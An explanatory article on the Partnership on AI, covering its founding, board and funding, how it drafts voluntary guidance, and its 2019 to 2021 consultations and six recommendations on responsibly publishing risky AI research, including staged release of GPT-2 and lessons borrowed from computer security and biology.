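# The Partnership on AI and its norms for publishing and deploying AI

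## What the Partnership on AI is and how it writes its guidance

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit organisation that brings together technology companies, civil society groups, universities and media organisations to write guidance on artificial intelligence. Five large technology companies founded it in 2016. PAI has no legal power, and its documents are recommendations. They cover, among other subjects, how researchers should publish risky work, how developers should document machine learning systems, and how companies should label AI-generated media and release large AI models. PAI calls its member organisations Partners and its method multistakeholder, meaning that several kinds of organisation with different interests write a text together. It describes itself on its *About Us* page as "not a trade group or advocacy organization".

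### Founding and tenets

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. Google acted together with DeepMind, its London AI laboratory. The founding press release, preserved in AmCham Norway's *Industry Leaders Establish Partnership on AI Best Practices*, describes most of the Partnership's design. The companies would provide money and research resources, share leadership with outsiders, recommend best practices and publish the joint research under an open licence. The Partnership did "not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies".

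The founders had more than one reason to start the Partnership. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, one of the researchers behind the project, said in Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016) that companies were racing to improve their algorithms while research into the social effects lagged behind. Parloff (2016) suggested a less flattering but compatible motive in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, a news report for Fortune, writing that the project seemed aimed at least partly at defusing public worry about AI.

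Apple joined publicly in January 2017. PAI's documents differ on whether it counts as a founder. The ten-year timeline in *Progress Through Partnership* lists five founding companies, without Apple, while the older *Frequently Asked Questions* page lists six, including Apple.

Members also accepted eight founding principles, listed on the Partnership on AI's *Tenets* page. They promise to spread the benefits of AI widely, listen to the public, be accountable to a broad range of stakeholders and involve the business community. They also promise to protect privacy and security and to oppose uses of AI that would violate human rights or international conventions. They believe people should be able to understand how AI systems work. The third tenet commits them to "open research and dialogue" on AI's ethical, social, economic and legal implications, and the eighth to striving for a culture of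 cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers.

The third tenet covers only research on the implications of AI, so a company that keeps a new model secret does not break it. The eighth is broader but vaguer, since it leaves "openness" undefined. Both matter for PAI's later work on when researchers should withhold something from publication.

Most of the tenets are promises to make an effort, with verbs such as "seek", "strive" and "work to". Horvitz, who felt free to decide on Microsoft's behalf, told Xconomy that he had sensed "some legal review going on" at other companies over what the words might mean for business. At least some of these competitors seem to have seen the public text they were agreeing on as a possible liability.

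### Board, money and leadership

The founders first planned a board of ten, which grew to twelve when Apple joined. In an update reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017), PAI named six directors from outside the founding companies. They came from OpenAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the University of California, Berkeley, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the MacArthur Foundation and the Peterson Institute for International Economics. All twelve directors had equal votes.

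According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page, its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations. Google and DeepMind share one seat, which rotates between them each year. The directors approve PAI's overall strategy and research framework and decide on every membership application, so companies hold half the votes on these matters. The directors do not decide the content of individual projects, so companies have no formal vote on what a given document recommends. PAI's stated reason is to stop directors from dictating findings, including findings that run against the founding companies' profits.

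The division between the nonprofit and industry halves of the board can change. In 2017 the Partnership on AI counted OpenAI among its nonprofit Partners, but by January 2020 it listed OpenAI under industry in the Partner list attached to its *Letter from the Founding Executive Director* (2020).

PAI began with multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. It is now funded by yearly contributions from each for-profit Partner, which it used to call membership dues, and by philanthropy, which has included grants from foundations such as Ford, Knight and Sloan. Its revenue was $7.25 million in 2017 and $10.53 million in 2018, and it projected $8.14 million for 2019.

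To guard against influence, the Partnership on AI (PAI) treats "primary corporate funding" as general support that the giver cannot tie to a project. The word "primary" leaves room for exceptions. DeepMind, for example, underwrote a PAI fellowship on diversity and inclusion planned for 2020. The rule makes it hard for a company to pay for a particular conclusion, but it does less about PAI's need for its corporate Partners to renew their contributions.

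Two people have led the staff. Terah Lyons, who had worked on AI policy in the Obama White House, became founding executive director in 2017. She left on 31 January 2021, as she and Horvitz announced in *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair*. Rebecca Finlay, a vice-president of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and already a PAI director, became acting head in February 2021. The Partnership on AI made her chief executive later that year, after an international search, and she still held the post in July 2026.

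### Membership

Organisations apply to join, and the board decides whether to admit them. Membership grew quickly at first. In 2017 PAI announced 22 new members, eight companies and fourteen nonprofits, including Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. In April 2018 Lyons told a committee of the US Congress that PAI had more than 50 member organisations (*Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, 2018). By January 2020 it had over 100, in 13 countries. Only 23 of the Partners listed that month were companies, so nonprofits and universities made up a large majority of the members but held half of the board seats.

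Growth has since slowed. PAI added 13 Partners in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). PAI's *Our Partners* page showed 142 in June 2026, and a month later its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) put the community at more than 150 organisations in over 20 countries. These totals slightly overstate the number of independent members, because the list in the 2025 annual report has separate entries for Google, Google.org and DeepMind. The totals also don't show turnover. Several organisations have left, including Access Now, a digital rights group on the 2020 list.

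### How a document comes about

PAI's guidance usually starts with a convening, a meeting where staff ask Partners and other experts what a text should cover. For example, work on the guidance for deploying large AI models began with a workshop in April 2023, according to the Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2023* (2024).

A smaller group then takes on the subject. In 2018 these were working groups, which Partners chose to join, and each had two co-chairs, one from a company and one from a nonprofit. More than 120 representatives took part in the first three. Since 2019 PAI has also used steering committees, beginning with one on AI and the media. Taking part in these groups takes staff time, which a large company can spare far more easily than a small charity can. Lyons acknowledged to Congress that civil society organisations found this often unpaid work especially hard to support,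 and said PAI was preparing a programme to help them.

Staff at the Partnership on AI turn what they hear into a draft, a process the organisation describes as synthesising the insights of many people into "actionable guidance". They have real discretion because they must find wording for points on which a company and a human rights group disagree.

People outside the drafting group can comment before or after the first full draft. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute responded to the project on publishing AI research with Gupta, Lanteigne and Heath's *Report prepared by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) for Publication Norms* (2020). The institute was not on PAI's Partner list in January 2020, though Abhishek Gupta, the report's first author, also worked at Microsoft. PAI released a complete version of its model deployment guidance in October 2023 and asked for public comment.

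PAI then publishes the text and may keep revising it. It calls the deployment guidance a "living document". For some documents, PAI also recruits organisations to endorse the text publicly as named supporters. Ten organisations endorsed the synthetic media framework when it was published in February 2023.

In a few cases, supporters later report on what they did. In 2024, according to its timeline, the Partnership on AI published accounts from 16 organisations on their use of that framework. These accounts come from the organisations themselves, so they are better evidence of what a company is willing to describe than of how consistently it behaves.

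PAI now wants to make reporting routine. In July 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will record their actions and results, and an annual report that will assess those records. "The responsible AI field does not lack principles," Finlay said. "What it lacks is proof." The public will have access to the hub in spring 2027.

### Whose views a document expresses

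PAI's publications commonly carry a disclaimer saying that many Partners contributed but that the text does not represent the views of any particular one. This reflects PAI's rules on independence, under which Partners "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate".

The disclaimer lets a company's researcher argue for a strict recommendation without first getting the company's lawyers to accept it as a promise. It also lets a civil society group improve a text that it still considers too weak, and it lets PAI publish without unanimous consent.

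A company can help write a Partnership on AI (PAI) text without being bound by it, and can truthfully say that it took part even if it changes nothing in its own products. PAI presents adoption of its recommendations as one of several ways for Partners to participate, alongside attending meetings and joining committees. Membership or a line in the acknowledgements therefore doesn't establish that a company accepted a recommendation. That takes further evidence, such as a public endorsement, a change in company policy or a release that follows the recommended steps.

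### Norms, publication and deployment

A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that no law enforces. In computer security, for example, a researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the software's maker before telling the public. Voluntary guidance is an attempt to write such expectations down, or to create them where none exist. An organisation may follow all, some or none of the guidance, and the only penalty for not following it is damage to its reputation.

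Voluntary guidance can still influence the law in other ways. PAI has always said it does not lobby, but it set up a policy steering committee after its first policy forum in 2023, and in 2025 it contributed to drafting the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

Publication means making research public, whether as a paper, code, data or a trained model. Deployment means putting a system into use. In many fields these are separate events, often years apart. For example, publishing an article about a new drug does not make the drug available to patients.

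With AI, publishing a result can amount to deploying a system. The core of a trained model is its weights, the numbers it learned from data. If a laboratory posts the weights alongside its paper, anyone with suitable computers can run the model that day, adapt it and build products on it. A company can also deploy a model to millions of people through a website while publishing almost nothing about how it works.

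The recommendations in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* depend on which of four types of release a developer chooses. "Open access" covers any public release that includes the weights. "Research release" covers models that developers share in a restricted manner to demonstrate an idea, and that would need much more work before commercial use. The line between these two is hard to draw, because an experimental model with downloadable weights could plausibly fit either. The other two types are access through a controlled service and closed development inside the organisation. The choice has lasting effects, because once the weights are public, the original developer cannot, in practice, shut down the systems that others build with them.

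The overlap has also extended PAI's publication advice from papers to model releases. In 2022, Meta cited PAI's publication norms when it released OPT-175B, a large language model.

PAI's main instruments on publishing and deploying AI are, in order of date:

- **2019:** ABOUT ML, a project on documenting machine learning systems, with a reference document in 2021 and pilot projects from 2022.
- **2019:** the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build tools that detect manipulated video, in which PAI took part through its new media integrity steering committee.
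- **6 May 2021:** the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper with six recommendations for responsible publication.
- **27 February 2023:** "Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media", a framework for those who build, create and distribute AI-generated images, audio and video.
- **24 October 2023:** "Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment", for organisations that train models on which others can build many different applications.

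## How the Partnership consulted on publishing risky AI research, 2019 to 2021

PAI began its work on publication norms after one of its Partners, OpenAI, decided not to release a language model in full. OpenAI announced the model, GPT-2, on 14 February 2019. It could write coherent paragraphs in response to a prompt, and in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) OpenAI said it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse. OpenAI therefore published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It then adopted staged release, putting out weaker versions first and watching how people used them. The February version had 124 million parameters, or weights,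 and versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August. When OpenAI released the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it could not be aware of every threat.

### The dinner of March 2019

In early March 2019, PAI and OpenAI hosted a dinner to explore whether laboratories could usefully review research before publishing it. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes the evening on PAI's blog. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. They had to decide whether to publish the paper, code, training data and trained model for a hypothetical advance that someone might use maliciously. Some groups considered a breakthrough in generating video, and others automatic detection of software vulnerabilities or models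 for conversation and reading comprehension. One of PAI's working groups ran the same simulation at its own meeting.

In the discussions, the panels wanted an ordinary risk assessment, covering how likely and serious misuse would be, what resources it would take and what people would lose if publication came late. They also asked how much time a refusal to publish would gain. Other laboratories were probably close behind, so a company acting alone might delay similar work by only a few months or years, and a news leak could force it to publish sooner. The delay would help little unless the company used it, for example to warn people who could build defences. Many participants also thought it easier to prevent harm when designing a project than after paying for a result that the company might have to withhold.

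OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 suggests that one laboratory's delay can last longer when others choose to copy it. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, but nobody had yet publicly released a full-size version. Other developers, including Hugging Face, had adopted staged releases of their own.

After the dinner, PAI surveyed 20 AI researchers. One group thought openness was still the best norm in almost all cases, another thought review before publication might be appropriate and useful, and a third preferred sharing within trusted groups. All three groups agreed that if the field restricted openness at all, it should standardise the rules across organisations.

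Leibowicz and colleagues called the sample unscientific, and it shows very little about the field. They did not give the size of each group. Even in a random sample of 20, a group with a third of the answers could represent about 15 to 55 per cent of all researchers. This sample was not random, and if the respondents were the dinner guests, as seems likely, they had just spent an evening practising review with a laboratory that favoured it. The survey is better evidence that informed people disagreed than of how many held each view. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a later survey of machine learning researchers, covered a related question. Its respondents thought the field should encourage researchers to share code, training data and trained models, but not require it.

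In June 2019 OpenAI, whose own decision had started the argument, began a research collaboration with PAI on questions that scientists could ask before publishing and on frameworks for making publication decisions. OpenAI was still taking part in PAI's publication norms project that November.

### What PAI took from other fields

PAI next looked at fields with longer experience of handling dangerous knowledge. Computer security was an obvious choice, since OpenAI had borrowed the phrase "responsible disclosure" from it. Under that field's norm of coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw warns the software's maker first, which allows time for a fix before the public learns of it.

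PAI's blog post *What Responsible AI Can Learn From the Race to Fix Meltdown and Spectre* (2021) discusses an unusually large example. Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in the design of computer processors, and fixing them took dozens of organisations. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for security flaws, was among those who discovered them in June 2017, and public disclosure came on 3 January 2018, according to SC Magazine. The chipmakers controlled the embargo. Red Hat, which distributes the Linux operating system to businesses, was not officially told until the end of November, its representative recalled in a discussion reported by TechTarget. The companies then had to rush out details and patches because speculation and working demonstrations of the attack had appeared, according to TechTarget's *Huge coordinated vulnerability disclosure needed for Meltdown*.

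The discoverers knew which companies to call, despite the strain, but with AI there is often no such company. The Partnership on AI gave the example of realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in the human visual system that no vendor can repair. A laboratory could warn researchers who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to be one. Checking those claims takes effort and invites accusations of gatekeeping. Even searching for the right people may reveal that a dangerous technique exists.

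In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Misuse of AI more often exploits a social habit. In one fraud, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, relying on the listener's trust in a familiar voice. That trust is useful, and no update can replace it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases. They deliberately left out the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion is not an argument against publishing such work overall.

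Other researchers drew the opposite lesson from computer security. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed access to language models to expose and guard against malicious uses. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students at Brown University who replicated GPT-2, pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several. But that month gives a vendor time to patch software, and nobody could change how much readers trust written text that quickly.

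Automatic detection is the closest thing to a software patch for fake media, but it misses some fakes. Researchers built a model called Grover to study machine-written fake news. When they used a detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect afterwards, unless the researchers retrained the detector on many of them.

Biology did have an official body to advise on publication. Two research teams had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in influenza research. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended removing details that could help others repeat the work. The following March, after seeing revised papers, it reversed its position and supported publication. PAI discussed the affair in *What the AI Community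 Can Learn From Sneezing Ferrets and a Mutant Virus Debate* (2020).

The board already had criteria from 2007, when it identified seven types of "dual-use research of concern", meaning work with legitimate aims that others could use to cause harm. The H5N1 research fell under at least two of them, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The board could use these categories to identify the papers as risky, but not to decide what to do with them.

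AI research had no comparable board, and its risks are harder to sort into classes. PAI considered borrowing biosafety levels, which set fixed precautions for each type of laboratory work with microbes. A given microbe's dangers are fairly stable, but the same AI technique can be used to help or to harm. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) gave the example of convincing dialogue, which can support people or manipulate them at scale. A laboratory can also lock a microbe sample in a freezer, whereas nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. PAI did not present biology as a success either, noting that a journal had published a method for synthesising horsepox in 2018 despite microbiologists' fears that the information could help someone bring back smallpox.

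PAI also looked at nuclear research and classified information, where it found the idea of partial release, in which officials can remove the sensitive parts of a document and publish the rest. But it wrote that in most cases the responsible course for AI research was probably to publish as openly as possible.

### The Montreal consultations

In May 2020 PAI opened the discussion to the public. With the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian nonprofit, it hosted two meetups on the 13th and 20th of that month. They were meant to produce clear recommendations for publishers, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020). The full report by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) combines the staff's own analysis with contributions from the meetups, without separating the two, so it is weak evidence of what the participants themselves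 wanted. It makes six proposals:

- Create tools for publication decisions, such as benchmarks or independent expert panels, and keep a record of the papers that reviewers reject as too risky.
- Allow longer papers, so that researchers have room for negative results.
- Build a network of peers who assess the risks and benefits of new models from the viewpoints of people in different social positions.
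- Require broader impact statements, as the NeurIPS conference had just begun to do.
- Require researchers to publish their expected results, including social effects, before they start a project.
- Revise peer review so that riskier papers face stricter requirements.

The page-limit proposal concerns the reliability of research more than its dangers. The institute's proposal on peer review bears most directly on PAI's question. Reviewers would use a list of specific risks, each weighted by how bad its consequences could be. Each reviewer would score the likelihood of each risk from 0 to 5, multiply it by the weight and add up the results. The journal or conference would then average the reviewers' totals. A paper whose average exceeded a set threshold could be rejected, sent to outside experts for further review or held to stricter conditions for publication.

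Suppose impersonation has a weight of 5 and biased output a weight of 2. A reviewer who rates their likelihood at 4 and 3 gives the paper a score of 26 (5 × 4 + 2 × 3). If a second reviewer arrives at 10, the average is 18, which hides how sharply they disagree. The total also depends on how finely the list divides the risks. The institute acknowledged that the procedure could wrongly class a model as low-risk, but thought it unrealistic to apply the strictest standard to every paper.

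The institute also examined seven possible drawbacks of stricter norms, including slower publication, less innovation and a "black market" in which rejected work circulates without scrutiny. It thought the black market unlikely, because researchers need recognised publications to advance their careers. It was more concerned that reviewers would shut out people who already had little influence in the field. To address this, it proposed a public list of rejected papers with the reasons, and a right of appeal. But a public list of the most dangerous papers could draw attention to dangerous ideas, so it would need careful wording.

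### The draft toolkit

During these discussions, PAI posted draft resources for researchers and asked for comments. The drafts came before the six recommendations of May 2021 and were more practical. The main draft breaks the decision to publish into four choices: when to release the work, to whom, in which parts and for what uses. It closely resembles the scheme that Ovadya and Whittlestone set out in July 2019, and PAI named both as contributors to its project.

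The Partnership on AI described five ways of timing a release:

- Delayed release means waiting until measures against harm are in place.
- Staged release means publishing weaker versions first and observing their effects.
- Evented release means waiting for an outside event, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work.
- Timed release means announcing a publication date in advance, which leaves a period for preparation.
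- Periodic evaluation means announcing a date on which the researchers will reconsider whether to release more.

Researchers can choose their audience by sharing work with trusted collaborators or experts, or by asking people to apply for access. They can also brief selected journalists in the hope of more careful reporting.

Researchers have finer control if they decide how to release each part of a project. They can describe an insight in more or less detail, or release a dataset that is large enough to check results but too small to train a powerful system. They can publish a smaller model, or code that trains on a single processor and would be hard to scale up to hundreds. They can also keep the model on their own computers and offer access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's programs send requests and receive outputs. With an API, the developer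 can limit how much each person uses the system.

The fourth choice is which uses to permit. A licence or contract can limit a model to stated purposes, forbid recipients from passing it on, or require them to consult the original team before putting it to a new use. PAI acknowledged that such terms may not deter people willing to break them, and that vetting recipients is difficult. Holding back parts of a project also makes it harder for other scientists to check the results. PAI expected most of these strategies to slow misuse and make it less convenient, not to prevent it permanently.

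Delaying publication can also hurt the researcher, because someone else may publish the same discovery first and take the credit. PAI suggested two ways to establish the date of an unpublished paper. The researcher could publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short string of characters calculated from its text. Nobody can reconstruct the paper from the hash, but once the researcher releases the paper, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the same text existed when the hash was published. Or the researcher could deposit the paper with a trusted party, such as a journal, that can vouch for the date.

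A hash of a paper reveals none of its contents, but leaves the work without peer review. Researchers who want review can submit the paper to a journal, though more people will then see it. PAI sketched a procedure in which authors would warn reviewers that they might want a delay, ask for a later publication date if the journal accepted the paper, and withdraw it if the journal refused that date. They would also keep a log of accepted but delayed papers to show to prospective employers.

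PAI's other draft resource was a list of questions for researchers. For some, researchers were to imagine that a year later they regretted publishing, or regretted not publishing, and describe what would have happened. Other questions covered who might want to misuse the work, whether those people had the money and skill to do it, how soon another group would make the same discovery, and how much it would cost to adapt the system for harm. Researchers were also to consider which communities would suffer most and whom to tell before release.

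The questions have no scores or threshold, so two teams could give the same answers and still make different decisions. PAI acknowledged that the guide lacked a taxonomy of harms and that researchers rarely have training in risk assessment. It raised the idea of a pool of outside advisers who would sign non-disclosure agreements. The pool could include security experts, social scientists, members of affected communities and science fiction writers.

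### A worked example

A laboratory might build a model that turns one photograph of a person and a voice recording into a convincing video of that person speaking. The model could dub films and help people who have lost their speech. It could also make a politician appear to say things they never said, or help a fraudster impersonate a relative.

The first consideration is when to release the model. The laboratory might release a version that produces short, low-resolution clips and withhold the full version until independent teams have tested ways to detect its output. It could review this decision every two months. Secrecy would protect little if a rival published an equally capable model, so the laboratory could state in advance that this would trigger release.

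The first audience would be detection researchers and the companies that run large video platforms. PAI's difficulty with finding someone to notify applies here too, because the laboratory would have to decide who counts as a detection researcher. It could start with people at known institutions, but that would exclude capable researchers elsewhere.

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. A new scientific insight therefore matters most to highly capable groups, code to less capable ones, and trained weights to anyone who can't afford the training. By this reasoning, the laboratory might publish this model's results in outline, along with a large collection of generated clips for training detectors, but withhold the code and weights. Outsiders could use the model through an API that marks every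 video as synthetic. The laboratory could also require proof of consent, much as the voice-cloning company Lyrebird made users speak particular phrases instead of accepting any recording.

The terms of use would forbid making videos of real people without their consent. A fraudster would ignore the terms, but the laboratory could cut off a customer who broke them.

Of the four choices, whether to post the full model's weights matters most. Once the laboratory posts them, it can no longer run a staged release or choose its audience, and it has little hope of enforcing its terms. Withholding them keeps the other options open, but only until someone else builds a similar model.

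### Coordination failures

The Partnership on AI wanted a shared approach because organisations depend on other people's choices. It listed eight situations that could arise if each organisation acted alone. In two of them, researchers are penalised for caution under another institution's rules. In one, a conference that requires authors to publish all their data rejects a paper because some data was withheld. In the other, researchers discover a danger halfway through a project whose funding depends on full publication. Conferences and funders could fix both problems by allowing exceptions.

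Careful researchers may also lose out to less careful ones. A competitor may launch a similar system while an organisation is still working on safeguards. A researcher who withholds a discovery may lose credit for it, which the hash was meant to prevent. A talented newcomer may join a laboratory with no review process because publishing everything is better for a career. Exceptions alone would not solve these problems, because rivals, including those who had never joined PAI, would have to accept similar limits.

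Two other situations are errors of judgement. An organisation may publish the parts of a project it believes are safe, and a student may then reconstruct and release the rest. Or a researcher may overlook an obvious harm to a vulnerable community. Coordination helps with these errors only if it brings in people who would notice them. A shared rule would not help if everyone applied it badly.

In PAI's remaining scenario, a company adopts an overly restrictive release policy in the name of responsibility when its real aim is to protect intellectual property. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute described a worse version, in which people with a financial stake in a model use "alternative release strategies" to suppress research on its dangers.

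Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company restricted access to a model to prevent misuse or to make money. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) recounts that OpenAI, a year after delaying GPT-2, chose not to release GPT-3 at all and sold access through an API. PAI's toolkit presented APIs as a way to control misuse, but an API also brings in revenue, so the choice of an API does not show which motive counted for more. PAI's proposed pool of advisers could have examined the company's reasons in private, but their non-disclosure agreements would have limited what they could tell anyone else.

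## The six recommendations for responsible publication of 2021

On 6 May 2021, PAI published the white paper that grew out of these consultations. The draft toolkit had offered research teams ways to release work they already considered risky. The white paper deals mainly with an earlier problem, which is how researchers, their managers and their reviewers come to notice a risk at all. The Partnership on AI made two recommendations to each of three groups:

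- Individual researchers should report additional information in their papers, and make it normal to discuss the effects of their work on society.
- Research leaders should review those effects earlier in a project, and commend researchers who point out negative ones.
- Conferences and journals should judge how well authors have thought about such effects, and set up a separate review for papers that may be too risky to publish in full.

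PAI called the recommendations a first step and asked for comments. Its meetings had produced no consensus. Some researchers thought the effects of their work were not their responsibility, while others felt responsible but didn't know what to do. PAI decided not to wait for agreement because it thought AI research was moving too fast.

### Scope and contributors

PAI limited the paper to the publication stage, including preprints and blog posts, and largely left aside how research is funded and turned into products. It also made little distinction between university and company research, because many AI researchers work for both.

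PAI chose the three groups partly because they are close to peer review and can change its culture and rules. They were also well represented among PAI's members and had been the most active in its meetings. Funders and policymakers, who can stop a project long before anyone writes it up, therefore received no recommendations.

Rosie Campbell, then on PAI's staff, led the project and the writing. PAI credited nine outsiders with significant contributions. Two worked for companies (Google and the software firm ServiceNow), and the rest came from Lancaster University, nonprofits, a British government advisory body and the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Another twenty people gave feedback, including researchers from DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI. The acknowledgements don't show who proposed or opposed each recommendation, or whether a company softened any of them.

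### Four parts of responsible research

PAI had noticed that people in its meetings used the same words for different problems, so it distinguished four kinds, all of which can arise in face recognition research. Research integrity concerns whether findings are honest and reproducible, for example whether the team reported its error rates correctly. Research ethics concerns how the team did the work, including whether the people in the photographs consented. Research culture concerns the working environment, for example whether a junior member can object without harming their career. Downstream consequences are the effects on society once others apply the research, such as a police force using the system to track people through a city.

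The white paper is about downstream consequences. A team can do well on the other three and still produce a tool for surveillance. PAI acknowledged that the four overlap, since researchers under pressure to publish quickly have less time to think about consequences.

PAI also discussed a fifth term, "broader impacts", which had caused confusion. The US National Science Foundation uses it for the benefits that grant applicants promise. In 2020, the NeurIPS machine learning conference used it for a required statement on both good and bad effects. Some authors thought the statement was meant to describe benefits, while others thought it was meant to describe harms.

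Campbell and other researchers later revised the scheme in *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* (Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues, 2022). They kept integrity and downstream consequences, but replaced research ethics with a wider category of harms from the research process, which covers data workers and bystanders, such as people near an experimental self-driving car. They also gave a good reason for keeping the categories apart: solving one problem can worsen another. For example, a technique that protects the privacy of research subjects may make possible a study whose results others use to invade people's privacy.

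The distinction also explains why PAI didn't simply send AI research to institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human participants in the United States. These boards generally consider risks to participants and ignore risks to everyone else. Much AI research is privately funded and falls outside their authority, and studies that reuse existing data may be exempt.

### What researchers would do

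PAI asked researchers to report three things in every paper, even if the conference or journal doesn't require them.

Under PAI's recommendations, authors would first explain their contribution and motivation. Readers should be able to tell whether a paper presents a new technique or a small improvement on a standard test, and to see what the work is for. PAI did not want to rule out research without an obvious use. But when the risks are plain, as with a method for manipulating video, it helps to know the legitimate uses (such as digital effects in films) and any countermeasures.

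PAI next recommended that authors discuss the downstream consequences of their work. It did not expect a complete forecast, and described the exercise as a way to build a skill that would improve with practice.

Finally, they would report how much computing the project used. Other scientists need this figure to repeat the work and can use it to estimate the environmental impact. It also shows how expensive it would be for a malicious group to train a similar model, though this estimate goes out of date because a small group may be able to afford a training run that only a large company could afford a few years earlier.

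PAI's other recommendation to researchers was to discuss the possible consequences of their projects. It suggested holding seminars on the subject, working with people from other disciplines, and asking colleagues and supervisors what might go wrong. It also suggested design fiction, in which researchers invent a product or a scene from the future to explore what a technology might do. Researchers can do all of this without permission, though a doctoral student may find it hard to raise such questions if their supervisor isn't interested.

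### What research leaders would do

PAI therefore asked research leaders, such as principal investigators and managers, to discuss a project's consequences while it is still an idea and easy to change. This could happen through a formal approval process or a regular conversation. Leaders could add a social scientist to the team, seek the views of communities that the technology might harm, or run an exercise in which some participants imagine damaging uses and others devise countermeasures.

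PAI cited several embarrassments that teams might have prevented by thinking about the risks earlier. In 2016 Microsoft suspended its Tay chatbot less than 24 hours after launch because the chatbot had picked up abusive language from users. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew an image dataset whose labels included slurs. PAI argued that if teams dealt with such problems early, journals and conferences would rarely have to withhold a paper.

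There is some evidence for involving other disciplines. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, described a British experiment in which nanoscientists applying for grants had to list the risks of their projects. Most named minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. The applicants who went further had involved specialists from other fields. This was a single experiment in another science, and more motivated applicants may have been more likely to seek out specialists.

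PAI also asked leaders to commend people who identify negative consequences. Researchers may fear that pointing out these consequences will lose them funding or a publication, provoke public anger, or delay a paper until a rival publishes first. PAI wanted leaders to treat such warnings as a valuable service.

Corporate influence on research was a sensitive subject in 2021. As *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) recounts, Google had fired the researcher Timnit Gebru while she was trying to publish a paper on the environmental costs and biases of ever larger language models. PAI, which Google had helped to found, did not name Gebru and referred only to "recent events in the community" that had raised concerns about corporate influence. It suggested that authors might disclose any edits their employers had made, but admitted that it didn't know how anyone would enforce this.

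Leaders find it much harder to praise a researcher for warning about their employer's main business than for warning about someone else's product. PAI proposed no protection for researchers whose leaders react badly.

### What conferences and journals would do

Researchers need publications to get jobs and grants, so conferences and journals have considerable influence over them. PAI recommended that reviewers assess whether authors have engaged with downstream consequences, much as they already assess whether authors know the earlier literature. Reviewers would look at the breadth, depth and relevance of the discussion, and a poor one would count against the paper. The discussion could be a separate statement, supplementary material or part of the main text. PAI also suggested flexible page limits, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute had favoured too.

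*It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), which first appeared in 2018, had already proposed that peer reviewers should expect authors to discuss the negative effects of computing research as well as the positive ones.

A reviewer who can judge whether a discussion is thorough may still be unable to judge whether a paper is too dangerous to publish. PAI therefore recommended that experts from several disciplines separately review papers that meet the normal standard but seem to pose a significant risk. The experts would first look for a way to publish the work in some form. They might remove certain details, release the work in stages or share the code only with people whose identity and purpose have been verified.

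NeurIPS had already tried something similar. In 2020 its organisers sent a group of advisers 13 papers that had strong technical reviews but raised ethical concerns. According to Prunkl and colleagues, the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statements or removed problematic datasets. The advisers evidently found conditional acceptance useful, although problematic datasets often concern research ethics rather than downstream consequences.

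### Reflection in proportion to the contribution

One idea behind the recommendations is that authors should think as hard about consequences as their contribution warrants. A short statement citing a fuller discussion elsewhere may be enough for a small advance, but authors should write a substantial discussion of their own for a breakthrough or a novel application.

PAI didn't want thousands of papers to repeat the same paragraph about risks they share, such as the use of face recognition for surveillance. It therefore advised authors to concentrate on the marginal capability their work adds, meaning what it newly allows people to do. PAI also mentioned how close the research is to an application and how much is at stake in that application. A system that predicts people's social or economic behaviour has fewer and more worrying uses than a new general method for training models, which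 has too many to trace.

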